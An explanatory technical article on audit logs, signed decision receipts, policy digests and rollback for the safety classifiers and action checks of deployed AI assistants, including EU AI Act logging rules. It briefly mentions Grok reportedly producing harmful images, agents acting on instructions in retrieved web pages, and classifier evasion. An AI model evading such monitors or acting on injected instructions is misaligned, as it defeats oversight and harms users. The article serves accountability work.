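# Receipts, audit logs and rollback for the decisions of deployed AI assistants

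## Decisions, policy versions, receipts and rollback explained

An AI assistant is a language model that an organisation uses to answer people's questions or act for them, for instance by sending e-mails or issuing refunds. The operator is the organisation that runs the assistant and sets its rules. For each request, software around the model decides whether to refuse it, pass it to a different model or let the model answer, and whether to allow or block any action the model proposes. Each decision has an affected person, who may be the user or a third party, such as the recipient of an e-mail. The decisions follow rules that operators change often, and some of those rules turn out to be wrong.

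An operator needs both records and rollback to deal with a faulty rule. Rollback puts an earlier rule back in force, so the operator doesn't have to leave the faulty one running while it writes another. Records let a reviewer establish afterwards which rule produced which decision, so the operator can find the people it treated wrongly.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a small case from June 2026. The writer asked Claude Fable 5, then a new model from the AI company Anthropic, "What is protein?", and the question triggered a downgrade to a less capable model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic had replaced the rule or the old rule had produced a different result the second time, but a proper record of the two decisions would show which had happened.

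### The path of one request

A classifier usually checks a request first. This is a program, often a small AI model, that estimates whether the request belongs to a category the operator cares about. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request to the Fable models and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A sentence in an attached document can therefore trigger a block even if the user never typed it.

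A classifier typically outputs a number. The moderation models that OpenAI offers to developers return a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or violence. A higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in that category. A threshold then turns the score into a yes or a no. For example, the sample code in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* tests whether the violence score exceeds 0.5. The classifier and threshold together make up a classification rule, which sorts a request into a category and so determines how the system treats it.

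A policy then determines what action follows from the category. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. Anthropic's arrangements for Fable vary the response by category. In Anthropic's apps, a request that the classifiers place under offensive cybersecurity goes by default to an older model, Opus 4.8. A request about dual-use biology (work that could serve medicine or weapons) goes to Opus 5. An attempt to extract the model's private reasoning gets no fallback.

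Assistants that act as well as talk need one more outcome, asking a person. Engineers have borrowed a division of labour from access control, the part of computer security that determines who may open what. An enforcement point sends a request to a policy decision point, which applies the policy and returns a decision for the enforcement point to carry out. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) imagines an agent, meaning an assistant that works through software tools, that tries to refund 450 dollars. The decision point can allow the refund, deny it or require a human's approval, and code wrapped around the refund tool carries out the decision.

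*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) sets a standard format for this exchange. The enforcement point sends the requester's identity, the action and the resource, and the decision point returns true or false, optionally with reasons. Some designers want more than two possible results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds human review for actions that are lawful but consequential, and *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) has five possible results, including changing the action and deferring it. A chat assistant has the same two parts, even if nobody uses those names for them. The classifier and its policy make the decision, and the software that switches models enforces it.

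In the system that Shaw tested, the decision point first confirms that it and its policy engine hold the same version of the policy. It then looks up counters and the tool's registration, evaluates the policy in two separate engines that must agree on every rule, and checks permissions and budgets. It writes the record before it answers, while other designs write it afterward.

### False positives and false negatives

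The protein question was a false positive, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines as a classifier firing on content outside its scope. The same paper defines the opposite error, a false negative, as in-scope content that the classifier misses.

Low error rates can still produce many errors, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. It flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, in a hypothetical batch of 10,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, the check would catch 78 harmful conversations and miss 22 (false negatives). It would also flag 99 of the 9,900 harmless conversations (false positives), so more than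 half of the 177 flagged conversations would be harmless. The 78% was measured against another classifier's verdicts, and that classifier presumably makes mistakes too.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so where to set it depends on which error does more harm. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, while a wrongly blocked student would only be annoyed. In August 2026 it narrowed the rule, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing.

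A user may complain when the assistant refuses a harmless question, but has no reason to complain about getting a dangerous answer that the rule should have stopped. False negatives therefore tend to surface only when a reviewer goes back over stored decisions.

### Why rules need version numbers

For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution (its written account of what to block and allow), built new training data from it and retrained the classifier. Users still dealt with "the biology classifier", but it now applied a different rule. An operator needs to store and number such rules to tell them apart. A policy artifact is the stored object that holds a rule, such as code, a written policy or trained weights with a threshold. A policy version is one numbered state of that artifact, which nobody edits after release. A correction gets a new number, and the old version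 stays on file.

A date is a poor substitute for a policy version number because an update may not reach every platform at once. Anthropic updated the classifier in its own apps and on its own platform on August 6, with Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and other cloud services to follow. Until those services were updated, two people could send the same question in the same minute and have different rules applied to it.

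A model's name can also stay the same while the model changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the moderation model it calls omni-moderation-latest, and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. An operator who keeps the score threshold at 0.5 for a year could therefore still end up with a different rule.

*CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents and keeping evidence of what they did, requires each receipt to copy the policy's fingerprint from the entry written when the decision was made. The software never recomputes the fingerprint from the current policy file, which someone may have edited since.

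### Hashes, signatures, chains and trees

Such a fingerprint is called a hash. A hash function takes any sequence of bytes and returns a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256. The same bytes always give the same hash, changing even one comma gives a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. The hash of a policy version's exact bytes is its policy digest. The digest is a safer identifier than the version number, because an engineer could give two different files the same number by mistake.

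A digital signature shows who signed a piece of data, which a hash alone does not. The signer computes the signature from the data and a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. A customer or regulator can therefore check a signed decision receipt (the record of one decision, naming the policy version applied) without relying on the operator's database.

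Signing entries one by one would not stop someone from quietly removing a whole entry. A hash chain ties the entries together. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $h_i$ its hash, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ means joining two strings end to end, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Suppose someone alters the second of five entries. The stored $h_2$ no longer matches it. Correcting $h_2$ only moves the problem along, because $h_2$ went into $h_3$, and so on to the end of the chain.

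This check can miss two kinds of damage. First, someone with full control of the database can alter an entry and recompute every later hash. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) exposes such a rewrite only if an outside party holds a copy of the newest hash from before the change. Second, entries can be lost from the end of the log. In Shaw's refund example, the database crashes just after the payment and loses its last few seconds of writes. The shortened chain still verifies, even though it has no record of the $450 refund. Integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries, is therefore different from completeness, meaning that every decision has an entry.

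A Merkle tree lets a checker confirm a single entry faster than checking a long chain from the start. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example of a log with four records. The log's keeper hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two resulting hashes together to get a single root. A change to any record changes the root. To prove that record 2 is in the log, the keeper supplies the hash of record 1 and the joint hash of records 3 and 4. The checker hashes record 2, combines it with the supplied hashes in order, and compares the result with the root. This proof needs two supplied hashes for a log of four records, and about twenty for a log of a million.

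Hash-chained audit logs go back at least to *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998). Certificate Transparency, specified in the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), uses Merkle trees to keep public logs of website certificates append-only. As Schneier and Kelsey noted, all such cryptographic methods can reveal that entries were deleted but cannot prevent the deletion.

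### A log, a receipt and a notice

Engineers keep logs to find out why software is slow or broken. A typical entry records that a payment went through. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that such logs seldom link the payment to what the user wanted or to whoever approved it. A decision receipt makes this kind of link for a single decision by tying that decision to a policy version. An audit log stores receipts and related events in order, for a reviewer who may read them months later and know nothing about the servers.

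A notice gives the affected person the outcome, and perhaps a reason, in terms that person can use. In an example from the standard by Gazitt and colleagues, one denial has two explanations. The administrator's is that the request failed policy C076E82F, and the user's is "Insufficient privileges. Contact your administrator."

Even a detailed notice may fall short of a receipt. The sample refusal in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for developers, contains a message identifier, the model, the category "cyber" and a one-sentence explanation. If another model answers instead, the response names that model too. The response gives no version number for the classifier or the policy, so a developer who saved every such response could prove that a refusal took place but not which rule caused it. Some decisions come without any notice. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would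 make visible a safeguard on AI-development requests that had until then been hidden from users.

### Rolling back a rule and undoing what it did

Rollback affects only future requests. If a faulty rule let the 450-dollar refund through, restoring the old rule does not bring the money back. Similarly, a user who received a dangerous answer because a threshold was too loose still has that answer after the rollback.

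Some effects of a rule continue after it is withdrawn. When a conversation on Anthropic's API falls back to another model, the system can send later requests straight to that model for about an hour. If Anthropic withdrew a faulty classifier at noon, a conversation flagged at 11:50 might stay with the weaker model until nearly 1:00. No model declines those later requests, so they lack the usual fallback marker, and a search for refusals alone would miss them. In the Claude apps the effect can last longer, since the model picker stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. A customer may also have paid for a mistaken refusal, because Anthropic charges for biology refusals even when they arrive before any output.

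Putting such things right is separate work, and it starts from a list of the people concerned.

### What a reviewer asks afterwards

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe auditing as something that happens after the fact. The auditor has to determine whether the recorded behaviour matched the user's intent and the authorisation in force at the time.

To explain a decision, a reader needs to know what was decided, under which rule, on what input and by whose authority. A recorded "allow" shows what was decided, though Shaw cautions that it does not prove the action ran. Identifying the rule requires the policy version, and preferably its digest. If the classifier examined files and search results along with the user's message, the message alone cannot explain the verdict. An agent may have acted on its user's instruction or on a sentence in a web page it retrieved, and *Data Governance for Generative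 and Agentic AI* includes that distinction in what the policy engine receives with each proposed action.

A single receipt doesn't show who else was treated the same way. To find out, the reviewer needs the whole audit log and a way to search it by policy version. Even then, the search returns more than the affected set, which contains only the decisions that would have come out differently without the fault. For the protein question, it would return everyone whom the same version of the rule sent to a weaker model, including those whom a correct rule would also have sent there.

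## The view that the operator's ordinary logs are enough

An operator's engineers often already log the request, the outcome and the version of the software that handled it, which may be most of what such a search needs. On one view, these logs are enough for most decisions, and an operator should add to them only where a wrong decision could do serious harm.

### Why most decisions need only a short record

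Nobody will ever ask about most of an assistant's decisions. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, the check lets 9,823 through, and all but 22 of those are harmless. Full records of these decisions would cost money to store. They would also contain everything the classifier read, perhaps including medical questions and other people's letters, which a thief could steal or an employee could browse. Making the assistant wait until each record is safely stored would slow every answer. A short entry with the outcome and the version avoids most of these problems.

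The guide in aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* gives engineers a procedure for deciding whether existing logs are enough. They consider the system's purpose and the situations in which it could cause harm, then ask the developers whether those situations would show up in the existing logs. If not, they define a new event to log and weigh its benefits against its drawbacks.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that met part of its legal logging duty with records its developers needed anyway, to debug the AI and understand errors that customers reported. The team installed Langfuse, an open-source program that records the inputs, outputs, delays and costs of calls to a language model. The records identified the customer organisation but not the individual user. Identifying individual users would have meant changing the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with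 privacy.

### How Open Policy Agent logs a decision

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source policy decision point that works from written rules. The sample entry in OPA's *Decision Logs* records a request to read the page "/salary/bob". It contains the input, the result ("true"), the time, the client's address, the rule OPA consulted, and the revision of the bundle (the package of rules) OPA had loaded. OPA returns a unique identifier with each decision, so an operator that saves the identifier can later match a complaint to its log entry.

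Entries like this could be enough to find the people whom a faulty rule affected. Suppose an assistant's software sends OPA a classifier's score for each request, and revision 7 of the rules blocks every score above 0.5. The operator later decides that the threshold should have been 0.7. It can find the wrongly blocked requests by searching the log for revision 7 and scores between 0.5 and 0.7. The search would fail if the fault lay in the classifier's trained weights, because the weights are not in OPA's bundle. The entries would identify the faulty classifier only if the engineers had included its version number in each query.

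Logging adds little delay because OPA uploads its entries later. It collects them in a buffer, compresses them into batches and sends the batches to a log server at intervals. If the server returns an error, OPA puts the batch back in the queue and tries again, waiting longer after repeated failures.

Under this arrangement, some decisions may never reach the log. To protect a slow log server, an operator can cap the number of entries that OPA buffers per second, and OPA drops any above the cap. With a cap of 100, if OPA makes 150 decisions in one second, 50 get no entry, although all 150 take effect. The settings on pkg.go.dev also include a maximum size for the memory buffer, and a long enough outage of the log server would fill a buffer of any fixed size. A crash can lose whatever is still in memory, much like the missing refund entry in Shaw's example. Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration*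 describes an extended version, Enterprise OPA, that can buffer on disk or not buffer at all, but memory is the default. GitHub's *Fix discarded logs on chunk upload failure* records an old fault in how OPA retried uploads, in which one failed upload caused it to discard the decisions still waiting behind it.

OPA's log entries sometimes lack the data needed to rerun a decision. A rule may call a function whose result can change between calls, such as a request to a website. OPA can store these results in the log entry, but it removes them if they make the entry too large to upload. A reviewer can then see what OPA decided but may be unable to reproduce it.

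Operators can also leave things out on purpose. A masking rule can remove a password, for example, and the entry lists the erased fields, so a reader can tell that something is missing. A drop rule discards the whole entry. One example in the documentation discards the entry for every request that a particular rule allowed. This saves a lot of space and does no harm if the operator only worries about wrongful refusals. But a drop rule like this would discard the entries for all 22 harmful conversations that the check missed, because the check allowed them.

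### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the main law reflecting the proportionate view. It distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, who uses the system in its work. The operator of an assistant may be either or both. The Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk.

The first paragraph of the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.

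The second paragraph sets the amount of detail. The system must allow a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and must be able to record events relevant to any of these:

- situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification, meaning a change that its original assessment did not foresee;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after its release;
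- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

Only the third paragraph lists specific fields, and it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The list leaves out inputs that produced no match, so the log need not include a face that the system wrongly failed to recognise. *Engaged AI Governance* counts the missing names of human checkers as a gap in the company's compliance, but the requirement to record those names would apply only if the company ran a biometric system of this kind.

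Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*), and Article 26 requires the same of deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep theirs under their own sector's record-keeping rules.

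Keeping logs for six months is probably enough to investigate a fault that users notice quickly. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its biology rule within a few months of launching Fable 5. A fault that surfaces after a year is harder to investigate, because the logs may be gone. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, twenty times as long. An authority could then read how the system worked in general but find no record of what it did to a particular person. Authorities will have a right to demand the logs, but the provider will have chosen how much detail to put in them.

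### Which assistants the Act covers, and from when

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, they now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The regulation gives late technical standards, late national authorities and the resulting costs as reasons. It does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. It also did not postpone affected people's right to an explanation, so until December 2027 they can ask for explanations that no logging duty under the Act supports.

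Annex III covers fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An assistant that answers a question about protein or refunds an online shopper would normally fall outside these fields. The same language model can fall within them if a company uses it to screen job applicants, a case that *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) examines. A company that changes an assistant's intended purpose in this way also takes on the provider's duties.

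Even within the listed fields, a system can fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, though the provider must document its assessment and register the system. Under the 2026 amendment, AI in a product does not count as a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that each organisation has to decide for itself whether its use is high-risk.

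The Act will also exempt high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company could launch a hiring assistant in November 2027 and keep it outside the logging rules until its design changed significantly. It is unclear whether a new classification rule would count as a significant change.

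### The unfinished standards

The Act leaves technical detail to standards. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. Mahale found no such reference for any standard under the Act.

Two logging standards are in development. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, supplies the technical foundation, while the European prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act. In June 2026, the international text was in final draft and the European one was open for comment until 20 August. iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* listed 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition of the ISO text. Publication on that date would give providers less than six months before the first duties begin.

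The European draft follows the same proportionate approach. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) groups the events to log by the purposes in Article 12, provides for continual reassessment of which events to log, and has a separate part for remote biometric identification. The final version could still specify what an ordinary entry must contain. Mahale notes, however, that the European Commission listed no fields when it requested the standard. It told the drafters, in 32 words, to cover all the elements of Article 12, which a provider would already be working from.

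### What ordinary logs can miss

Mahale's main objection is that a provider could log enough to serve every purpose in Article 12 and still be unable to explain a contested decision. Suppose a hiring assistant retrieves a company policy, calls a scoring tool and then recommends rejecting an applicant. A log of the recommendation would not show whether an outdated policy or a wrong score had caused it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that when several agents share a task, no single log contains the whole decision.

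A stricter reading of the Act would solve part of this. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding compliance gaps, flags logs that record only a sample of events and logs that aren't linked to the system's version. An operator trying to find everyone affected by a faulty rule would want both gaps closed. But Article 12 doesn't mention sampling or version numbers, so a provider could reasonably dispute that reading.

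*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, calls current logs "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was meant to decide or check. These logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. For example, a company might tell its recruiters that an assistant only suggests a ranking, while the busy recruiters reject everyone below tenth place without looking at their applications. Every log entry could be accurate, and a reviewer would still not learn that the assistant was in effect making the decisions.

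The paper proposes a minimum record with six elements. The record would note each transfer of authority between a person and the system, and compare the system's declared role with its observed role, which would expose the recruiters' habit. It would also include the points of human oversight and who owned the final decision. The last two elements are grounding signals and repair episodes, terms from the study of conversation, where grounding means establishing that both sides understand each other and repair means fixing a misunderstanding.

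The paper illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024 for wrong information from its website chatbot. These examples make the gap easy to see, but they do not show how often such failures happen or how much the extra records would help.

Defenders of ordinary logs can reply that human oversight is a separate duty under Article 14, so a missing record of oversight does not by itself make a log inadequate under Article 12. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) partly supports them, since it treats Article 14 as the stronger basis for demanding richer records. But it also warns that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence that anyone could have overseen the decision.

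Defenders of ordinary logs reply that existing tools can store much of what is missing. *Traccia* (2026) builds on OpenTelemetry, a common open-source standard for tracing what software does. It adds the model's identifier and hashes of the input and output, and its review process records who approved a decision and any comments they made. Timestamps could also show that a recruiter approved forty rejections in two minutes. It is much harder to log whether a recruiter who took longer read the applications, and this would be equally hard with the six-element record.

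Adding fields to a log does not help a reader who distrusts the operator. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the European Commission's online forum Futurium, argues that most agent logs are the operator's own account in the operator's own database, so an outsider has no independent reason to believe them.

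## The view that every decision needs a signed receipt

Engineers who want every decision to leave a signed receipt start from an outsider's distrust of the operator's database. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, writes that a dishonest operator or an intruder can change or omit entries in a central log without anyone noticing. In Farley's design, software signs a small record at the moment of each decision, and a customer, a regulator or another company can keep a copy and check it.

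Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, argues for signed receipts using the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot. By Kamimura's account, Grok produced millions of harmful images in January 2026 while xAI said that moderation was working, and outsiders could not check whether Grok had refused any requests. Signed records of refusals would have given xAI some evidence to show them, though they could not have proved that Grok made no unrecorded images.

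### Recording the decision rather than the action

Most audit software writes an entry when an agent acts. B (2026), in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, points out that this leaves no record of an action that never took place, and proposes recording the decision instead. If the refund tool keeps the log and the policy decision point refuses the 450-dollar refund, the tool never runs and the log has no entry, but a decision receipt exists whether the refund is allowed or refused.

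B proposes that operators sign records of refusals and protect them as carefully as records of permissions, because people often need records of refusals and operators seldom keep them. B gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because a refused refund leaves no payment for an accountant to reconcile.

Decisions to permit a request also need receipts, because a user who gets a dangerous answer has no reason to report it. Those receipts may be the only place to find the error.

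An assistant can also decide to wait. If the refund needs a manager's approval and the manager never replies, a log of completed events stays empty. B therefore requires a record as soon as a request enters any state that someone may later ask about. The receipt for the hold shows that the refund was waiting for approval, but not whether anybody was working on it.

A refusal receipt is good evidence that nothing happened only if the action cannot go ahead without permission. If the decision point only gives advice, the assistant's software may have paid the refund anyway. B wants each record to state whether the component that made the decision also enforced it.

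Kamimura covers refusals and permissions with two records per request. The system writes an attempt record before any safety check begins. Afterwards it writes exactly one outcome record, which is a refusal, a generated answer or an error. An auditor can then test whether

$$N_{\text{attempts}} = N_{\text{refusals}} + N_{\text{answers}} + N_{\text{errors}}$$

Suppose a day's log holds 1,000 attempts, 40 refusals, 952 answers and 5 errors. The outcomes add up to 997, so three attempts have no recorded outcome. They may still be in progress, or someone may have removed the records. Comparing totals won't reveal a deletion if the operator removes both an attempt and its outcome.

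### The fields of a receipt

Farley designed the format mainly for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to software tools. A program placed between the agent and its tools checks each call against the operator's policy and issues a receipt. The August 2026 revision defines six kinds of receipt, including one for contests between AI models. The kind that matters here is the access decision receipt. An invented one for the refund, with the long hashes shortened, could look like this:

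```json
{
  "payload": {
    "type": "protectmcp:decision",
    "issued_at": "2026-11-03T09:14:27Z",
    "issuer_id": "sb:issuer:7Hq2vNcR4tKd",
    "tool_name": "issue_refund",
    "decision": "deny",
    "reason": "amount_over_limit",
    "policy_digest": "sha256:3be1...90fa"
  },
  "signature": {
    "alg": "EdDSA",
    "kid": "sb:issuer:7Hq2vNcR4tKd",
    "sig": "5c07...e2b4"
  }
}
```

Five fields of the payload are compulsory:

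- `type` is the kind of receipt.
- `issued_at` is the time of issue, with its time zone.
- `issuer_id` identifies whoever issued and signed the receipt.
- `tool_name` is the tool that the agent tried to use.
- `decision` is the result: allow, deny, limit the rate of requests, or hold the action until a person approves it.

The signature part also has three required fields: the algorithm (`alg`), the identifier of the signing key (`kid`), which must match `issuer_id`, and the signature itself (`sig`).

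Everything else is optional, including the policy digest, which a reviewer needs to find the decisions a faulty policy version made. These are the main optional fields:

| Optional field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `reason` | A short code for why the policy gave this result |
| `policy_digest` | A hash that identifies the policy in force |
| `agent_tier`, `required_tier` | The agent's level of trust, and the level the tool requires |
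| `session_id` | An identifier for the session, which must not contain personal information |
| `action_ref` | A hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, the permissions it needs and the time |
| `payload_digest` | The hash and size of an input or output too large to include |
| `previousReceiptHash` | A link to the receipt before this one, which forms a hash chain |
| `iteration_id` | A label that groups the steps of a longer task |
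| `evidence` | Claims the decision relied on, such as whether a customer had consented |
| `sandbox_state` | Whether the agent was running in an isolated environment |
| `hook_latency_ms` | How long the policy check took |
| `committed_fields_root` | A Merkle root over salted hashes of fields, so that the holder can reveal some fields and keep others private |

The sample receipt does not show the refund amount. Farley forbids operators from putting prompts or tool inputs in a receipt, so that a stranger can hold one without seeing private content. The required fields therefore cannot distinguish two refunds that the same tool refused at the same instant. Adding `action_ref` may not help, because that hash leaves out the amount and the customer. To match a receipt to a complaint, an operator would need to include a hash of the input or its own reference number.

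A separate kind of receipt, the restraint receipt, can record whether the policy blocked a tool call or the agent declined to make it. Someone reviewing a faulty rule would want to know which happened, because withdrawing the rule would not change the model's own refusals.

### What the signature covers

A signature applies to exact bytes, but software can write the same receipt in many ways, for example with the fields in a different order or with extra spaces. Farley therefore has the signer and the checker each convert the payload to a standard form, with sorted field names and no extra spaces. The signature covers the whole payload in this form. The algorithm and the key identifier are outside the payload and unsigned, but changing either one makes the check fail.

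Small ambiguities in the signing rules can make genuine receipts look forged. The June revision contradicted itself about which bytes to sign, so two programs that followed different parts of the text would have rejected each other's receipts. Michael Msebenzi, a reviewer, found the contradiction by building an independent checker. The August revision resolves it but still permits an older layout with its own signing rule, so a checker must first work out which layout a receipt uses.

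### Where a checker gets the key

A stranger checking a receipt needs to get the operator's public key from somewhere other than the receipt. Otherwise a forger could write a receipt in the operator's name, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key, and the signature would still verify. Farley considers an enclosed key worse than no signature at all, because it gives false assurance. The operator should publish its keys at a standard address on its own website or supply them to customers directly. Anyone with a trusted copy of the key can check receipts offline.

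If someone steals the private key, every receipt signed with it becomes suspect, including old ones, because the thief can write any date on a forgery. Farley recommends changing keys and publishing the period in which each was valid. These steps do not expose a backdated forgery unless an outside party recorded a time by which each genuine receipt existed.

Customers also need the old public key to check an old receipt. An operator could take a retired key off its website, by accident or on purpose, and leave customers unable to check their receipts. A customer who may need a receipt years later should save the public key with it, along with some proof of where the key came from.

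### How to compute and publish a policy digest

In the June revision, Farley defined the policy digest simply as a hash of the policy document. The August revision sets out a method, so that anyone with the same files gets the same result. Suppose the refund policy consists of two files, `customers.cedar` and `staff.cedar`, written in Cedar, a language for access rules. The method has three steps:

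1. Hash the exact bytes of each file separately.
2. List each file's name with its hash, sorted by name, and add the name of the policy engine and the name of the method.
3. Convert this list to the standard form and hash it.

In symbols, if file $i$ has name $n_i$ and contents $f_i$, the policy digest is

$$D = H\big(\mathrm{canon}(m, g, [(n_1, H(f_1)), \ldots, (n_k, H(f_k))])\big)$$

where $H$ is SHA-256, $\mathrm{canon}$ is the conversion to standard form, $m$ is the name of the method and $g$ the name of the engine. Sorting the list means that the order in which a computer happens to read the files makes no difference. Renaming a file does change the digest, because the names are in the list.

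Farley forbids joining the files end to end and hashing the result once. Suppose the engine applies one file to customers and the other to staff, and an engineer moves a rule permitting large refunds from the start of the staff file to the end of the customer file. The joined text and its hash would stay the same, even though customers can now get large refunds. With separate hashes, both files' hashes would change. Putting a marker between the files would not reliably fix the problem, because the same marker could occur inside a file.

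The operator then publishes the files and their hashes on its website, at an address that contains the digest. Anyone can download them, repeat the three steps and compare the result with the digest in a receipt. If the two match, the files contain the exact rules that the receipt refers to.

If the operator does not publish the files, an outsider can use the digest only as a label. Receipts with the same digest refer to the same policy, so the outsider can collect every decision attributed to a faulty version but cannot find out what that policy allowed. If the operator also keeps secret how it calculates the digest, even an auditor who later receives the files cannot confirm that they produce it. Early versions of Farley's software had a similar problem because they calculated the digest differently for each policy engine and cut it to 16 characters. Farley now advises checkers to treat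 those digests as labels.

The method suits written rules better than trained classifiers, because it is designed for text and a classifier's weights are binary data. Publishing the weights could also help people evade the classifier. An operator could instead publish a short settings file containing the threshold and a hash of the weights, so that the policy digest would identify the weights without revealing them. An outsider could then confirm that the threshold was 0.5, but could not work out what score the classifier would give a particular question.

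Farley also requires anyone checking the policy to compare the receipt's digest with that of the policy now in force. This makes sense when an agent presents a receipt as a current permission. But when a reviewer investigates a rule the operator has withdrawn, the two digests should differ, and the reviewer needs the old files.

### A stricter profile for regulated companies

The policy digest, the reason and the chain link are optional in Farley's format. Gomes Marques (2026), in *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents*, proposes a stricter version for companies with legal record-keeping duties, including those under Articles 12 and 26 of the EU AI Act. It requires the policy digest, the chain link, `action_ref` and a hash of the associated data. Every refusal needs a reason code from a documented list, and every receipt needs a timestamp from a recognised timestamping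 system.

The operator must also keep the policy itself for as long as the applicable law requires. A checker must reject any receipt whose digest does not match a policy in the records prepared for the auditor, so that the operator cannot submit a digest without the policy it identifies.

The profile also covers cases where no policy check took place. If a classifier crashes and the assistant answers anyway, a receipt marked "allow" would suggest that a policy had approved the answer. Gomes Marques requires the operator to mark the event as an observation instead, or to issue no receipt.

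Another rule covers failures of the signing system. If the system is down for ten minutes while 300 actions go ahead, the next receipt must record how many receipts are missing and when the outage started and ended. A reviewer would then know that the log has a gap, but not what happened during it.

The stricter rules require each issuer to put all its receipts in a single chain, so a busy assistant would have to queue the receipts from thousands of simultaneous conversations or divide the work among several identities, each with its own key. The operator must also keep the data behind each hash for the full retention period, so it ends up storing much of the private content that a short receipt leaves out.

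Gomes Marques presents the profile as an addition to Farley's format, but the current versions conflict. To link each receipt to the previous one, Farley hashes the whole previous receipt, including its signature, whereas Gomes Marques hashes only its payload. The two formats also encode signatures differently. Farley's August revision added the result that holds an action for approval, but the profile, dated two days later, does not allow it. So the 450-dollar refund could get a valid Farley receipt while it waits for a manager, but not one that meets the profile.

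### Receipts that name several policies

Several sets of rules may apply to the same action, and a reviewer needs to know which of them determined the result. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe AgentBound, a system that checks each action against three:

- the delegation, which sets out what the owner has authorised the agent to do;
- the owner's constitution, a signed document with rules about when the agent should act, ask or stop;
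- the site's action contract, which describes what the action does on the outside service and whether it can be reversed.

Each check can permit the action, require a review or deny it, and the strictest result applies. In the paper's sample receipt, an advertising agent wants to launch a campaign. The delegation permits the launch, but version 3 of the constitution requires a review, so the final decision is to wait for a person's approval. If version 3 proved faulty, a reviewer could search for receipts that name it. The separate results would also show which launches the delegation alone would have permitted.

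The receipt identifies the constitution by version number and hash, but the site contract only by version. If a site edited its contract without changing the version, a reviewer could not tell from the receipt. The sample receipt leaves out the site contract, so it would not help a reviewer who suspected the contract was at fault.

The agent signs the receipt first. The AgentBound service then signs the receipt, the agent's signature and the final decision together, so a later change to any of them makes signature verification fail. If the same organisation runs both, though, the second signature does not come from an independent party.

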